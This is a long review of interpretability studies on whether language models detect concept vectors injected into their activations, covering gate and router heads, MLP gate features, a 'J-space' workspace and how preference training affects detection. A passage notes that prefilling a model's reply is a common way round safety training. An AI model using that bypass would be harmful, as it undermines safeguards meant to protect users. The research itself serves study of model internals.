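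Accuracy varied widely between concepts. With the informative document, the model's choice at layer 62 was correct 99.7% of the time for programming and 95.6% for truth, but only 0.4% for cats and 0.2% for bread. The model chose programming in 43% of all trials, so its high accuracy on that concept partly reflects a bias toward choosing it.

These results show that a later position can use the stored keys and values to detect an injection and recover some of its content. The model need not represent the injection as an intervention to do this, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues do not claim that it does. They also did not look for the attention heads involved.

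### Ten positions and "none"

Zou and colleagues looked for such heads in three smaller models: Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. In the prompt, they tell the model that a researcher may have added a concept vector at one of ten positions, and they list ten candidate tokens, such as "assess", "explore" and "suppress", each with a label. The model has to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". It therefore has to determine whether there was an injection at all, which Godet's localization test did not require. They take the option with the highest logit at the first output position, out of the eleven allowed, as the model's answer.

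The researchers used digits, letters and number words as labels, in normal or shuffled order. With shuffled labels, a model can't succeed just by associating "3" with a certain place in the list. The table shows averages over these six versions.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct position, with injection | 54.5% | 44.3% | 66.0% |
| Correct "none", without injection | 89.4% | 62.8% | 87.8% |

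Random guessing among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time, so all three models localize injections well above chance. However, on trials without an injection, LLaMA correctly answered "none" only 13% of the time with shuffled digits and 27% with shuffled number words. Each version had only 30 such trials, but the failure is too large to be explained by the small sample. In those two versions, LLaMA usually names a position whether or not there was an injection, so its answers are weak evidence that it detects injections. Gemma also answered "none" on only 50% of the trials without an injection when the number words were shuffled.

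The concepts were also an atypical sample. Zou and colleagues first tested nearly all English words in each model's vocabulary, kept the 300 that the model localized best, and divided these into sets for training, validation and testing. They ran the final tests with different candidate tokens, so the results are not an artefact of particular prompts, but the accuracies describe the concepts that work best. For comparison, the researchers drew 100 concepts from the bottom of a shortlist of 3,000 words that had passed a first round of screening. With ordered digits, the models localized these in 1.7% (Qwen), 21.0% (LLaMA) and 18.3% (Gemma) of trials.

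The injections were also very strong and very early. The researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best localization. The vector they added was three to six times as long as the residual stream at that position. They added it after the first layer in LLaMA and Gemma and after the fourth in Qwen, so later positions had almost no layers in which to read the altered token's normal state. If the models compare the altered state with anything, it is more likely the nine other candidates.

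When Zou and colleagues replaced a candidate word with either the concept word or a random one, the models identified its position in only 1% to 11% of trials. This is some evidence against the idea that an injection this early acts like replacing the word.

Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same length, with ordered digits as labels. Qwen identified the position in 0.8% of trials, LLaMA in 6.7% and Gemma in none of 180,000. All three models named a position about as often as they did without injection. Zou and colleagues take this as evidence against a generic anomaly detector. The result rules out a detector that responds to size alone, but not an anomaly detector that covers only certain directions. The comparison also favours the concept vectors, because the researchers picked the best of them from a whole vocabulary but did not select the random directions. In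 Qwen, the poorly localized concepts did hardly better than the random directions.

### Gate heads and router heads

To find out where the answer comes from, Zou and colleagues examined the residual stream at the last position of the prompt, layer by layer. In the middle layers, injected trials in which the model went on to name a position already differed from those in which it answered "none". The trials separated clearly by injection position only in later layers, and did so quite suddenly, at layer 24 in Qwen, 17 in LLaMA and 29 in Gemma. The residual stream therefore contains something related to whether the model will report an injection at earlier layers than those where the location is easy to read.

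The researchers searched the layers just before this transition for attention heads that control whether the model names a position. They used activation patching, only at the last position of the prompt. They used an optimisation procedure to look for the 32 heads whose outputs, when copied from an injected run into a clean run (one without injection), most increased the model's preference for naming a position over "none". In a separate search, they looked for the 32 heads whose clean outputs, when copied into an injected run, most reduced this preference. They call the heads in both sets gate heads.

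In new trials, copying the gate heads' outputs from injected runs into clean runs raised the rate of position reports from 11% to 42% in Qwen, from 37% to 69% in LLaMA and from 12% to 63% in Gemma. Restoring the heads' clean outputs in injected runs raised the rate of "none" answers from 38% to 82% in Qwen, from 25% to 61% in LLaMA and from 24% to 81% in Gemma. The raised "none" rates are not far below those of clean runs, so most of the injection's effect on reporting disappears without the gate heads' response.

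The gate heads make up only 3% to 4% of all heads in these models, but in the layers the researchers searched, they make up 14% of the heads in Qwen and a quarter in LLaMA and Gemma. The procedure also chose them for the effect they then had, so that effect alone is less informative than two other results. Random sets of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect, and heads chosen with ordered digits also worked with the five other versions of the labels.

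The two searches agree on only 16 to 18 of the 32 heads in each model, so the label "gate head" describes the effect of a group of heads more than the function of any one head. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* argues more generally that a transformer can spread one function across several heads and use one head for several functions.

Naming the injection's location depends on far fewer heads. Zou and colleagues replaced the output of each head in an injected run with its clean output, one head at a time. Most replacements made no difference to how often the model named the correct position. The largest drops in accuracy came from replacing one head in LLaMA and two each in Qwen and Gemma, all in the layer where the location becomes clear in that model. They call these router heads.

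After an injection, the router heads attend more to the token right after the altered one, rather than to the altered token itself. In the prompt, this next token is usually the word "TOKEN" that introduces the next candidate. Its position must therefore have picked up some trace of the injection in an earlier layer. Because it comes after the candidate's label, it can also carry information about that label, which would make it a convenient place for the heads to read the answer.

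The researchers then injected a vector at one position and forced the router heads to attend only to the token after a different candidate position. Qwen reported this second position in 63% of trials, LLaMA in 70% and Gemma in 36%. They reported the position that had received the vector in 2%, 4% and 28% of trials, respectively. The router heads therefore seem to pass on the label of whatever position they attend to, whether or not a vector was injected there. The effect is weaker in Gemma, which more often reported the injected position when the labels were ordered digits.

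Patching both groups together shows how they interact. The table gives the share of clean runs in which the model named a position, for each set of outputs patched in from an injected run.

| Outputs from an injected run | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Router heads only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gate heads only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
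| Both | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

The router heads' outputs contain the location, but they rarely lead to a report without the gate heads' response. The same holds in injected runs, where the models still answered "none" in 76%, 54% and 74% of trials when the researchers set the gate heads to their clean outputs and the router heads to their injected ones.

Part of the gate heads' influence passes through the router heads. In the third row, the researchers held the router heads at their clean outputs. When they let the router heads respond to the patched gate heads, Gemma's rate rose from 42.7% to 62.6%.

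In a further test, Zou and colleagues made the outputs of the gate heads and router heads conflict about where the injection was. In a clean run, they replaced the gate heads' outputs with those from a run with the injection at, say, position 2, and the router heads' outputs with those from a run with the injection at position 7. They did this for all pairs of different positions.

| Reported position | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
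|---|---|---|---|
| The router heads' position | 38.0% | 37.8% | 40.1% |
| The gate heads' position | 2.9% | 3.2% | 4.9% |
| Each other position, on average | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.0% |

When the models report a position, it is mostly the one the router heads indicate. In another 33% of trials, however, LLaMA reports one of the eight positions that neither group indicated, which fits its general tendency to name positions without good reason.

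This result partly reflects how the researchers found the gate heads. While searching for the set used here, they held the router heads' attention on the correct position, so that the search would favour heads that affect whether the model reports anything over heads that mainly convey the location. The test therefore shows that the two functions can be separated, but not that the models separate them this cleanly.

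Zou and colleagues see the interaction as indirect support for Lindsey's criterion of metacognitive representation, because the location does not become an answer by itself. This is a reasonable argument that the model does not translate the altered state directly into a label. But Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel's objection still applies, because a gate head could respond to a familiar direction in its input and raise the preference for an answer without representing that something is abnormal.

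### How well a head reads a change

The models localize some concepts much better than others, even at the same injection layer and strength. This may be because attention scores depend on the dot product of a query and a key, so a change in the key affects the score only to the extent that it lies along the query's direction. If the query is (2, 0), adding (4, 3) to the key raises the product by 8, while adding (0, 5), a change of the same length, has no effect. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* describes the same dependence in language models, where high scores arise when features in keys and queries align along a few shared directions.

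Zou and colleagues measured how much the keys in the gate heads changed and how the queries responded, comparing 100 well-localized concepts with the 100 poorly localized ones. The well-localized concepts changed the keys only slightly more than the others did, but the queries responded to the change much more strongly and more consistently at the right position. As a result, the average score of the token after the altered one rose by 1.70 in Qwen for well-localized concepts and by 0.32 for the others. If a head had divided its attention equally among ten positions, the first increase would raise that position's share from 10% to about 38%, and the second to about 13%. The increases were 2.14 and 0.91 in Gemma, and 0.68 and 0.39 in LLaMA.

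An attention head sums the changes in the values, weighted by its attention, so large changes contribute little if they occur where the head barely attends or if they cancel out across positions. The researchers broke these changes down into components. The five largest components were 1.04 to 1.22 times as large for well-localized concepts, while their alignment with the heads' attention was 1.13 to 3.85 times as strong.

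To test whether these components affect the answer, the researchers subtracted them from the gate heads' outputs in injected runs. The table shows how often the models then named the correct position for the well-localized concepts.

| | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified injected run | 48.3% | 69.3% | 83.7% |
| Without the change in attention weights | 38.8% | 67.8% | 74.1% |
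| Without the change in values | 4.4% | 54.3% | 13.9% |
| Without the five largest components of the change in values | 5.1% | 57.4% | 13.5% |
| Without all other components | 44.6% | 67.1% | 81.2% |

In Qwen and Gemma, a few components account for nearly all of the effect. Removing the change in values hurts performance far more than removing the change in attention weights. Most of the gate heads' contribution therefore seems to come from altered content at the positions they attend to, and less from a shift of attention among unaltered content, although the calculation assigns the joint effect of new weights and new content to the values. With both changes removed, LLaMA still finds the right position in 49.8% of trials, so its gate heads explain much less of its performance.

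The interventions show that these components contribute to the reports. It is uncertain whether better alignment is why some concepts do better, because Zou and colleagues only compared two groups of concepts and did not change the alignment directly. But the groups differed little in the size of the changes, so it is unlikely that the models just detect larger changes. This small difference also fits the earlier evidence that detectors cover some directions and not others.

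### Comparing a reply with an earlier intention

Attention might also let a model check one of its own replies against what it had been about to say. Lindsey tested this in Claude models without mentioning injections. He showed the model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then wrote the model's reply himself (a technique called prefilling), using a random word such as "bread". In the next turn, he asked the model whether it had meant to say that or it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually replied that it was an accident.

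He then repeated the conversation but injected the vector for "bread" over the tokens of the sentence, before the prefilled reply. The text stayed the same, but the model called the word unintended less often. In some replies, it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Lindsey tested 50 combinations of sentence and word, and Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the model was calling its reply unintended.

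Two controls narrow the explanation. The vector for an unrelated word did not have the same effect, so the model was not merely confused by a disturbance. The effect also disappeared when Lindsey injected the matching vector after the reply, while the model read the question about whether the reply was an accident. If the concept only had to be active while the model considered its answer, this later injection should have worked at least as well.

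A model could judge whether it intended a reply by working out again from the text what it would have said, or by using what it had computed before the reply. An injection leaves the text unchanged, so the model must rely at least partly on the earlier computation. Because the injected positions come before the reply, attention has to carry their influence to the later answer.

Lindsey suggests that "concordance heads" could make the comparison. He takes the term from *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025). If the query for the reply and the key for the earlier intention both represent "bread", their product is large and the head attends strongly to the earlier position. If the reply is "bread" but the model had been about to say "clock", the product is small. A strong response from the head could then signal to later layers that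 the reply was intended.

A mechanism of this kind would have ordinary uses. Information about whether a word was likely in its context helps a model predict what comes next. It could also help the model detect when a user has prefilled its reply, a common way of getting around safety training.

A simpler explanation is possible, however. Lindsey injected the vector over the whole sentence, not just at the position from which the model would have replied. This may have made the sentence seem related to bread, so that the model accepted "bread" as a sensible association without relying on any earlier intention. He acknowledges that the model could be using anything between the raw input and a fully formed plan to say the word. The vectors do not distinguish between these possibilities either, because he recorded them when the model had just read the word and was about to talk about it. A head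 that matches the reply against earlier content would respond whether that content was a plan or only an altered representation of the sentence, and no one has yet identified such a head in this task.

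## One general detector or several narrow circuits

The MLP features in Gemma 3 27B and the attention heads in smaller models affect reports in different tasks. They could be parts of one mechanism that models use to monitor their own states, or of separate circuits with little in common.

Lindsey describes both possibilities. A general mechanism would maintain a global representation of the model's "thoughts" and use it to answer arbitrary questions about them. Narrow circuits would each support one kind of report. He thinks his experiments provide no evidence for the general mechanism, although they don't rule it out. The two hypotheses predict different results:

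| | General detector | Narrow circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Ablating the components behind one task | Impairs other tasks too | Mainly impairs that task |
| Best layer for injection | Similar for all tasks | Different for different tasks |
| Failures | Tasks tend to fail together | Tasks fail separately |
| Training on one task | Improves other tasks | Improves other tasks little |

A mechanism can be general across concepts without being general across tasks. One circuit in Gemma 3 27B is fairly general across concepts, since the vectors for many different concepts suppress the same gate features. But Macar and colleagues traced it only for the question about injected thoughts.

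Tasks can also share components without sharing a detector. Any two yes-or-no questions depend on the components that produce the words "Yes" and "No", even if the model recognises the relevant states in completely different ways. For there to be a general detector, the tasks would have to share components that respond to altered or unusual states. A model could also combine the two designs, with several specialised circuits using one shared representation.

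### Where injections work best in Claude Opus 4.1

Lindsey bases his case for narrow circuits mainly on a comparison of layers. Besides asking models about injected thoughts and prefilled replies, he tested whether a model can distinguish an injected concept from the text it is reading. Concept vectors come from a model's activations on text, so an injection might just make the model "read" words that are not there.

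He showed the model a sentence and injected the vector for an unrelated word, such as "bread", over the sentence's tokens. He then either asked what word the model thought about while reading the sentence or told it to repeat the sentence. Another language model scored the first kind of reply by choosing the closest match from ten words, nine of them random, so guessing would be right 10% of the time. A repeated sentence counted as correct only if it matched the original exactly.

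Lindsey used 50 sentence-word pairs. Claude Opus 4.1 could name the injected concept and still copy the sentence at intermediate injection strengths and in a certain range of layers. Every Claude model he tested did well above chance, even though he counted a pair as a success only if both replies were right. However, the Opus models did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately", so the result depends on the wording of the prompt.

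Lindsey suggests that the two instructions activate different attention heads. Heads in early layers might retrieve the text, while heads in later layers retrieve the concept. Alternatively, both kinds of information might be in the same layers but along different directions, and separate heads might retrieve each. He did not look for these heads. On either account, the model only has to select which information to retrieve, as it does in many ordinary tasks, without detecting that anything is abnormal.

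Injection about two thirds of the way through Opus 4.1 worked best both for this task and for reports of injected thoughts. When the model was asked whether it had intended a prefilled reply, injection worked best slightly past the halfway point and had no useful effect at two thirds. Lindsey concludes that different forms of introspection probably use different mechanisms.

The best layer for injection differs between the naming task and the prefill task, which is fairly good evidence for this. In both tasks, Lindsey used the same kind of prompt, injected over the tokens of the sentence and made the vectors in the same way, so the altered positions and the quality of the vectors can't explain the difference. A likely reason is that the heads that check a reply are just past the middle of the network, so an injection two thirds of the way through comes too late for them, but heads in later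 layers that retrieve the concept can still read it. If so, the two tasks use different heads to read the altered state, although they could still share later components.

The shared peak is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism. Lindsey counted a report of an injected thought as a success only if the model also named the concept, and the other task consists of naming a concept. The best layer may be the same because injecting there makes concepts easiest to name, so the comparison is little help in determining whether detection shares anything with the other tasks.

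Comparisons between models are also ambiguous. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best on all three tasks, which a better general detector could explain, but they were also the most capable models in the study. The pattern was different in a fourth experiment, where Lindsey told models to think about a word, or not to, while they copied an unrelated sentence. All models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, but the gap was typically larger in earlier and less capable models. He expects this kind of control to rely on very different mechanisms and says it may not require introspection.

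### Detecting an injection without naming the concept

Detection and identification also vary separately within a single task, but a success rate that requires both cannot show this. Suppose a model reports 40% of injections and can name 60% of the concepts, and the two are independent. The combined success rate is 24%. If that rate then falls to 12%, detection may have dropped to 20% or naming to 30%.

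Macar and colleagues avoid this problem with forced identification, in which the model's reply already begins with a claim of detection. In Gemma 3 27B, forced identification peaks at later injection layers than detection, which peaks at the middle layers.

Detection and forced identification were positively correlated only when the injection was in the middle-to-late layers. If Gemma's reports of an injection depended on first identifying the concept, the two should be correlated at every injection layer. Macar and colleagues conclude that the two mechanisms are mostly separate but may overlap in certain layers.

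The architecture alone could produce part of this difference. After an injection at layer 50, for example, the important gate feature in layer 45 cannot respond, but the vector can still promote the concept word. Good identification in the late layers may therefore result from ordinary steering rather than a second introspective circuit.

The interventions on the gate features are stronger evidence that detection and identification are separate, because they removed a much larger share of detections than of correct forced identifications. The activity of the most important gate also correlates even more weakly with forced identification (−0.088) than with detection. The models that Lederman and Mahowald studied often failed in the opposite way, detecting an injection but naming it incorrectly.

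All this is hard to reconcile with a mechanism that gives the model a full description of its current state. It is compatible with a detector that works across many tasks but registers only that something is abnormal, while other components identify the injected concept.

### Training on detection and testing other abilities

If several abilities depend on one mechanism, training one of them might improve the others. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling* (2026), Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested this in Gemma 3 27B, the same model in which Macar and colleagues traced the MLP circuit.

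Training used LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights in place and trains a small set of additional ones. One version of the model learned only to report whether a concept vector was present, and another also learned to name the concept. The researchers injected the vector at layer 42 with a strength of 1, and only over the prompt, so it was no longer steering the model while the model wrote its reply. They trained with 300 concept words and tested on 50 others.

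The prompts varied in wording and in the answers they asked for. Some asked for "yes" or "no", while one told the model to answer "east" if it detected an injection and "west" if it did not. Simply making "yes" more likely could not succeed with all of them. The test used prompts from the same collection but new concepts.

The table gives the results on the test concepts. The original model had a system prompt that told it to follow the instructions without adding anything, because it often failed to do so otherwise.

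| | Original model | Trained on detection | Trained on detection and naming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an injection when there is one | 37.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Reports an injection when there is none | 75.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Names the injected concept | 0% | 2.6% | 84.6% |
| Says nothing was injected, when asked for a name | 51.8% | 50.6% | 100% |

Training on detection produced perfect detection but hardly changed accuracy on the naming task, which was 26.6%, compared with 25.9% for the original model, averaged over trials with and without an injection. Thompson and colleagues infer that detection and identification might involve entirely separate faculties.

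The last row of the table suggests another reason for the poor transfer. In the naming task, the model has to give a set phrase such as "nothing detected" if there is no injection. The detection-trained model did so in only about half of the naming trials without an injection, although it never falsely reported an injection when asked whether there was one. Both tasks require the same judgment when there is no injection, so the model's skill did not carry over to a different way of asking for it. Part of the failure may therefore have more to do with the form of the answer than with identification.

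The untrained model's reports depend on format too. When Macar and colleagues required a rigid response format, Gemma 3 27B detected fewer injections, but the much larger Qwen3-235B did not.

Thompson and colleagues also tested deliberate control, using Lindsey's instructions to think or not to think about a word while copying a sentence. They measured how much more closely the activations matched the concept vector when the model was told to think about the word. Control improved slightly in the model trained only on detection (p = 0.12) and declined slightly in the other model (p = 0.06), but neither change was statistically significant.

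Finally, they injected a concept and, without letting the model name it, asked whether it was a living thing, where one would find it or what its opposite was, using six concepts for each question. The trained models did not appear to do better than the original. All three versions called concrete, symbols and spears "living". The model trained to name concepts sometimes revealed the concept in its answer, for instance by saying tulips would be found at "the tulip festival!"

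These results show that a model can learn to detect injections perfectly without gaining an ability it can use in other tasks. A high detection rate is therefore poor evidence of a general detector. This is the study's firmest conclusion, and it holds whatever mechanism the original model uses.

It's much less clear that the original model has no shared detector. Training makes whatever change reduces the error most easily, which may have been to build a direct path from the injected vector to the requested answer. It may also have improved a step that comes after a shared detector. Suppose the detector responds to 90% of injections, but the step that turns its signal into a "yes" succeeds only 40% of the time. The model then reports 36% of injections. If training fixes the second step, the rate rises to 90%, but the detector is no better and performance on other tasks doesn't improve. The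 lack of transfer is therefore weaker evidence against a shared detector than successful transfer would have been for one.

The other tests are limited for different reasons. The control test requires the model to produce a representation rather than notice one, so a detector wouldn't necessarily help. The property questions are closer to introspection, but six concepts per question are too few to reveal a small improvement. Even the model that could name most concepts failed these questions, which suggests that it had trouble using the concept to answer a new question, not just retrieving it.

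### A shared store of concepts that a model can report

The best evidence for a general mechanism comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

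They began with representations that the model is ready to put into words. For each layer, they calculated how a small change in the residual stream h at one position affects the final layer at that position and at later ones. They averaged the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Multiplying J by the model's final matrix gives one direction in the residual stream for each token in the vocabulary. Moving the residual stream along the direction for "lightning" makes the model more likely, on average, to say "lightning" now or later. The effect is averaged over many prompts because in a single prompt it would also depend on how that prompt uses the concept.

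Only a few of these directions are strongly active at any one time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term J-space for the set of states made by adding together a small number of them, usually no more than 25, with positive weights. An activation's J-space component accounts for at most 10% of its variance.

Different tasks can use the same J-space content. When the researchers swapped the direction for "France" with the one for "China" in prompts about the capital, language and continent of France, the model gave China's instead. Across 16 types of question, the swap produced the expected new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. The method fails fairly often, but the successes are what we would expect if many circuits read from a common representation, which is an important part of what Lindsey's general mechanism would need.

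Gurnee and colleagues also adapted the injected-thought test. They made concept vectors with Lindsey's method and split each one into its J-space component, which held only 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder. They scaled the two components to the same length and injected each separately over the user's message. The J-space component led the model to name the concept nearly as often as the pure directions for single words did. The remainder rarely did so, even at several times the strength. When the researchers also kept the concept from entering the J-space in later layers, the remainder had almost no effect.

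However, the experiment started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, so it measures forced identification rather than detection. After that opening, the model was likely to name something even without an injection, and its most likely continuation was "elephant". The results show which part of a concept vector allows the model to name the concept, but not which part would lead it to report an injection.

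Detection could depend on the other 93% or so of the variance. In Gemma, for example, how strongly a concept vector promotes its own name only moderately predicts detection. An injection might also first produce a signal of abnormality outside the J-space, which then enters the J-space when the model has to answer. The J-space can hold judgments as well as topics. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read suspicious search results, words related to a prompt injection (an attempt to plant instructions in the model's input) appeared there. But this was a judgment about the text, and it does not show that the model can judge its own activations the same way.

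Another test in the same paper seems to support detection outside the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage with a French sentence in it and replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The swap changed the model's answers when they asked it to name the language or an author who wrote in it, but the model still said yes when they asked whether the passage switched languages. They count this kind of anomaly detection among the automatic processes that do not depend on the J-space.

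The result is only loosely related to injected thoughts because the anomaly was in the text. The researchers also tested only eight passages. They replaced the name of the language rather than a signal that the sentences differed, so the model could still have a general signal for inconsistency, inside or outside the J-space, that the replacement didn't affect.

The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), distinguish global availability from self-monitoring. Information is globally available if many processes can use it. Self-monitoring requires the system to gather information about itself and include it in its reasoning. They find clear signs of global availability in the J-space but only preliminary signs of self-monitoring. They note that in earlier research, a model's explanation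 of how it added two numbers had little to do with how it had actually done so, which means a model can have a result available without having access to the process that produced it.

A shared workspace is compatible with narrow detection circuits, because several circuits could write their results into it and the model could then report those results in words. The workspace could also explain why the model can use an injected concept in many ways once it has access to the concept, but not how the model detects the injection.

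### Whether the MLPs and attention heads belong to one circuit

The two main studies of components in open models found that different components matter. Macar and colleagues found that MLPs mattered for detection and that no single attention head did. Zou and colleagues found small groups of attention heads with large effects on whether a model reports an injection. These findings may not conflict, because the studies differ in several ways that affect where the signal has to travel.

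| | Macar and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-4B, LLaMA-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B |
| Altered positions | From just before the question through the reply | One of ten earlier positions |
| Injection layer | Usually 37 of 62 | First layer, or fourth in Qwen |
| Required answer | Free reply | Label of a position, or "none" |
| Components tested | MLPs and attention | Attention heads |

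The most important difference is probably which positions were altered. According to Thompson and colleagues, Macar and colleagues followed Lindsey's procedure, so the vector was already present at the answer position. In the task used by Zou and colleagues, attention had to move the signal there, so attention heads should matter more even if the rest of the mechanism were the same.

Macar and colleagues may also have missed some heads because of the layer they chose for injection. In Gemma 3 12B, Zou and colleagues found the gate heads by searching layers 21 to 28 of 48. The same relative depth in Gemma 3 27B would be roughly layers 27 to 36, and heads in those layers cannot respond to an injection at layer 37. Macar and colleagues also tried injecting at layer 29, and removing single attention layers still had little effect. However, the MLPs at the answer position could still read the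 vector directly, so such heads might still matter for an injection at an earlier position.

The two sets of components could form a single chain. When the injection is at an earlier position, gate heads would bring part of the change to the answer position. Evidence carriers in the MLPs there would respond to it and suppress the gate features, which would weaken the default "No". With enough evidence, the model would report the injection. When the injection covers the answer position, the vector is already there, so the first step is unnecessary.

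An attention head transforms an injected vector with its own weights and scales the result by the attention it gives to the altered position. Suppose the vector is (2, 0), the head swaps its two numbers and the altered position receives 40% of the attention. Ignoring any change in the attention weights, the answer position receives (0, 0.8). An evidence carrier that reads the first number would respond to a direct injection but not to what the head delivers. Both cases could therefore involve the same gate features but partly different carriers.

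Both studies found that the model gives a negative answer by default, and that restoring a limited set of components to their normal outputs brings that answer back in many injected trials. Both also suggest that direction matters more than size. In the experiment by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues where only attention could carry the signal to the answer, the effect on "yes" first became visible about three quarters of the way through the network. This is close to the relative depth at which the gate features begin in Gemma 3 27B, which may be another similarity.

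But these similarities could also arise in separate circuits. Many tasks have a default answer, and components in any neural network respond better to some directions than to others. The most important gate feature in Gemma, which responds to emphatic uses of "no", may have no role when the possible answers are ten labels and "none". The router heads have no known counterpart in the MLP circuit, since the model did not have to report a position in the task used to study that circuit.

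A circuit shared by detection and localization would be modestly general. It would not necessarily also handle the question about prefilled replies, for which Claude Opus 4.1 is most sensitive to injections at a different layer.

No known experiment has tested whether the gate heads act through the gate features. Zou and colleagues leave open how MLPs process the signal at the answer position and whether the gate heads contribute to free replies.

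## How training creates or strengthens detection

Ordinary training includes no injections, so the mechanism behind the reports presumably serves some other purpose. Proposals about that purpose are conjectures, and Lindsey's apply more to the related tasks in his study than to the question about injected thoughts.

Training might produce a mechanism that tracks how likely each word was, which would help a model predict text and recognise a prefilled reply. Lindsey suggests another mechanism for the task in which Claude models told an injected concept apart from the sentence they were reading. A model predicts a character's behaviour better if it represents what the character believes and intends. Characters also describe their own thoughts, and to predict those descriptions, the model has to turn its representation of a mental state into a report. Training could later have extended this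 ability to the Assistant, the character that a chat model plays.

Macar and colleagues suggest that, in Gemma 3 27B, the direction separating detected from undetected concepts normally registers factual content, and that detection reuses it. When they projected passages from a large text corpus onto this direction, scientific abstracts and legal documents scored high, while opinion pieces, marketing copy and hedged statements scored low.

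All of these abilities would help a model predict text. If they were enough for detection, base models should be able to detect injections. A base model has completed only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token.

### From base model to chat model

Base models do not pass this test. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 42.3% of trials without one and in 39.5% to 41.7% of trials with one, at injection strengths up to 4. Lindsey found the same in base versions of Claude models, which generally had many false positives. None of them reported an injection more often in trials with one than in trials without one.

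OLMo 3.1 32B allows a finer comparison because its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each training stage. The stages were, in order, pretraining, supervised finetuning on example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning. Macar and colleagues tested all four checkpoints with Lindsey's 50 concepts.

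The base and supervised-finetuned checkpoints often produced claims of an injection, but these claims did not distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. The DPO checkpoint was the first to combine a false positive rate near zero with a moderate detection rate. At layer 25 and a strength of 4, the detection rate minus the false positive rate was −11.5 percentage points after supervised finetuning and +9.8 after DPO.

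The negative value means the supervised-finetuned checkpoint claimed an injection less often when there was one than when there was none. An injection may push a model that tends to say "yes" back toward answering "yes" and "no" equally often, as in the drift Godet suspected. It may also make some replies incoherent, and the judge counts those as failures to detect.

### What preference training contributes

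DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a frozen copy of the model from before this training as the reference.

In the formula for the quantity that training reduces, each "gain" is the change in an answer's log-probability compared with the frozen copy:

loss = −log σ(β × [gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer])

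σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting chosen before training. The loss depends only on the difference between the gains, so training can reduce the loss by making the rejected answer less likely. Supervised finetuning on good answers has no term that directly makes rejected answers less likely.

Macar and colleagues tested which part of DPO matters by training OLMo's supervised-finetuned checkpoint in several ways on the same 5,000 pairs, using LoRA. The table also shows how often each version both detected an injection and named the concept.

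| Training | Detection minus false positives (points) | Detected and named |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| Another contrastive loss, with a penalty for drifting from the original model | +14.3 | 6.8% |
| DPO without the frozen copy | +12.8 | 5.8% |
| DPO with the two labels swapped at random in half of the pairs | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| No further training | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| Supervised finetuning on preferred answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
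| The same, with a penalty for drifting | −15.6 | 4.8% |
| Supervised finetuning on rejected answers | −16.2 | 4.6% |
| DPO with all labels reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The successful versions all consistently contrast better answers with worse ones. Supervised finetuning on the good answers alone left the model unable to discriminate. The frozen copy is not essential, and a different loss works as well as DPO if it also contrasts the two answers.

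Training on random labels still raised the score from −11.5 to about zero, nearly half of the total improvement, so part of the change doesn't depend on which answer is better. Because the scores are differences, they don't show whether this part came from fewer false positives or more detections.

The subject of the training data mattered little. When Macar and colleagues left out one domain at a time, such as safety, code or mathematics, the score stayed between +8.3 and +14.2. Training on a single domain gave scores from +3.8 (safety) to +14.9 (multilingual data). The contrast may discourage unfounded claims in general, including claims of injected thoughts. This seems more plausible than preferences about multilingual answers teaching a model to inspect its activations, but nobody has tested it.

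DPO explains much less of the ability in Gemma. When Macar and colleagues applied it to the base version of Gemma 3 27B, the best score was +4.6, compared with +38.2 for Google's instruct model. They suspect that Google's training included stages or data they could not reproduce. The results also depend on DPO's β parameter. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 removed the effect in OLMo, and even 0.1 gave a negative score in Gemma.

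### A new detector or a firmer "No"

Post-training, the stages after pretraining, might build a detector. Or it might only teach the model to reliably answer "No" by default when asked whether it detects an injection, which makes a signal that was already there visible.

The simplest version of the second explanation does not fit the numbers for base Gemma. Its "yes" rate without injection is 42.3%, which corresponds to log-odds of about −0.3. If an injection added 2 to the log-odds, the rate would rise to about 84%, but it didn't rise at all. In the instruct model, the average detection rate is 38.2%. Even if the true false positive rate were 1%, an injection would have to add about 4 to the log-odds to produce that rate. Post-training therefore both lowered the starting point and made the answer depend much more on the injection.

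This calculation uses averages, so opposite effects for different concepts could cancel out. It also doesn't measure signals that never affect the answer. Linear classifiers can recover the location of an injection even from an untrained network, so base Gemma almost certainly contains traces of injections too.

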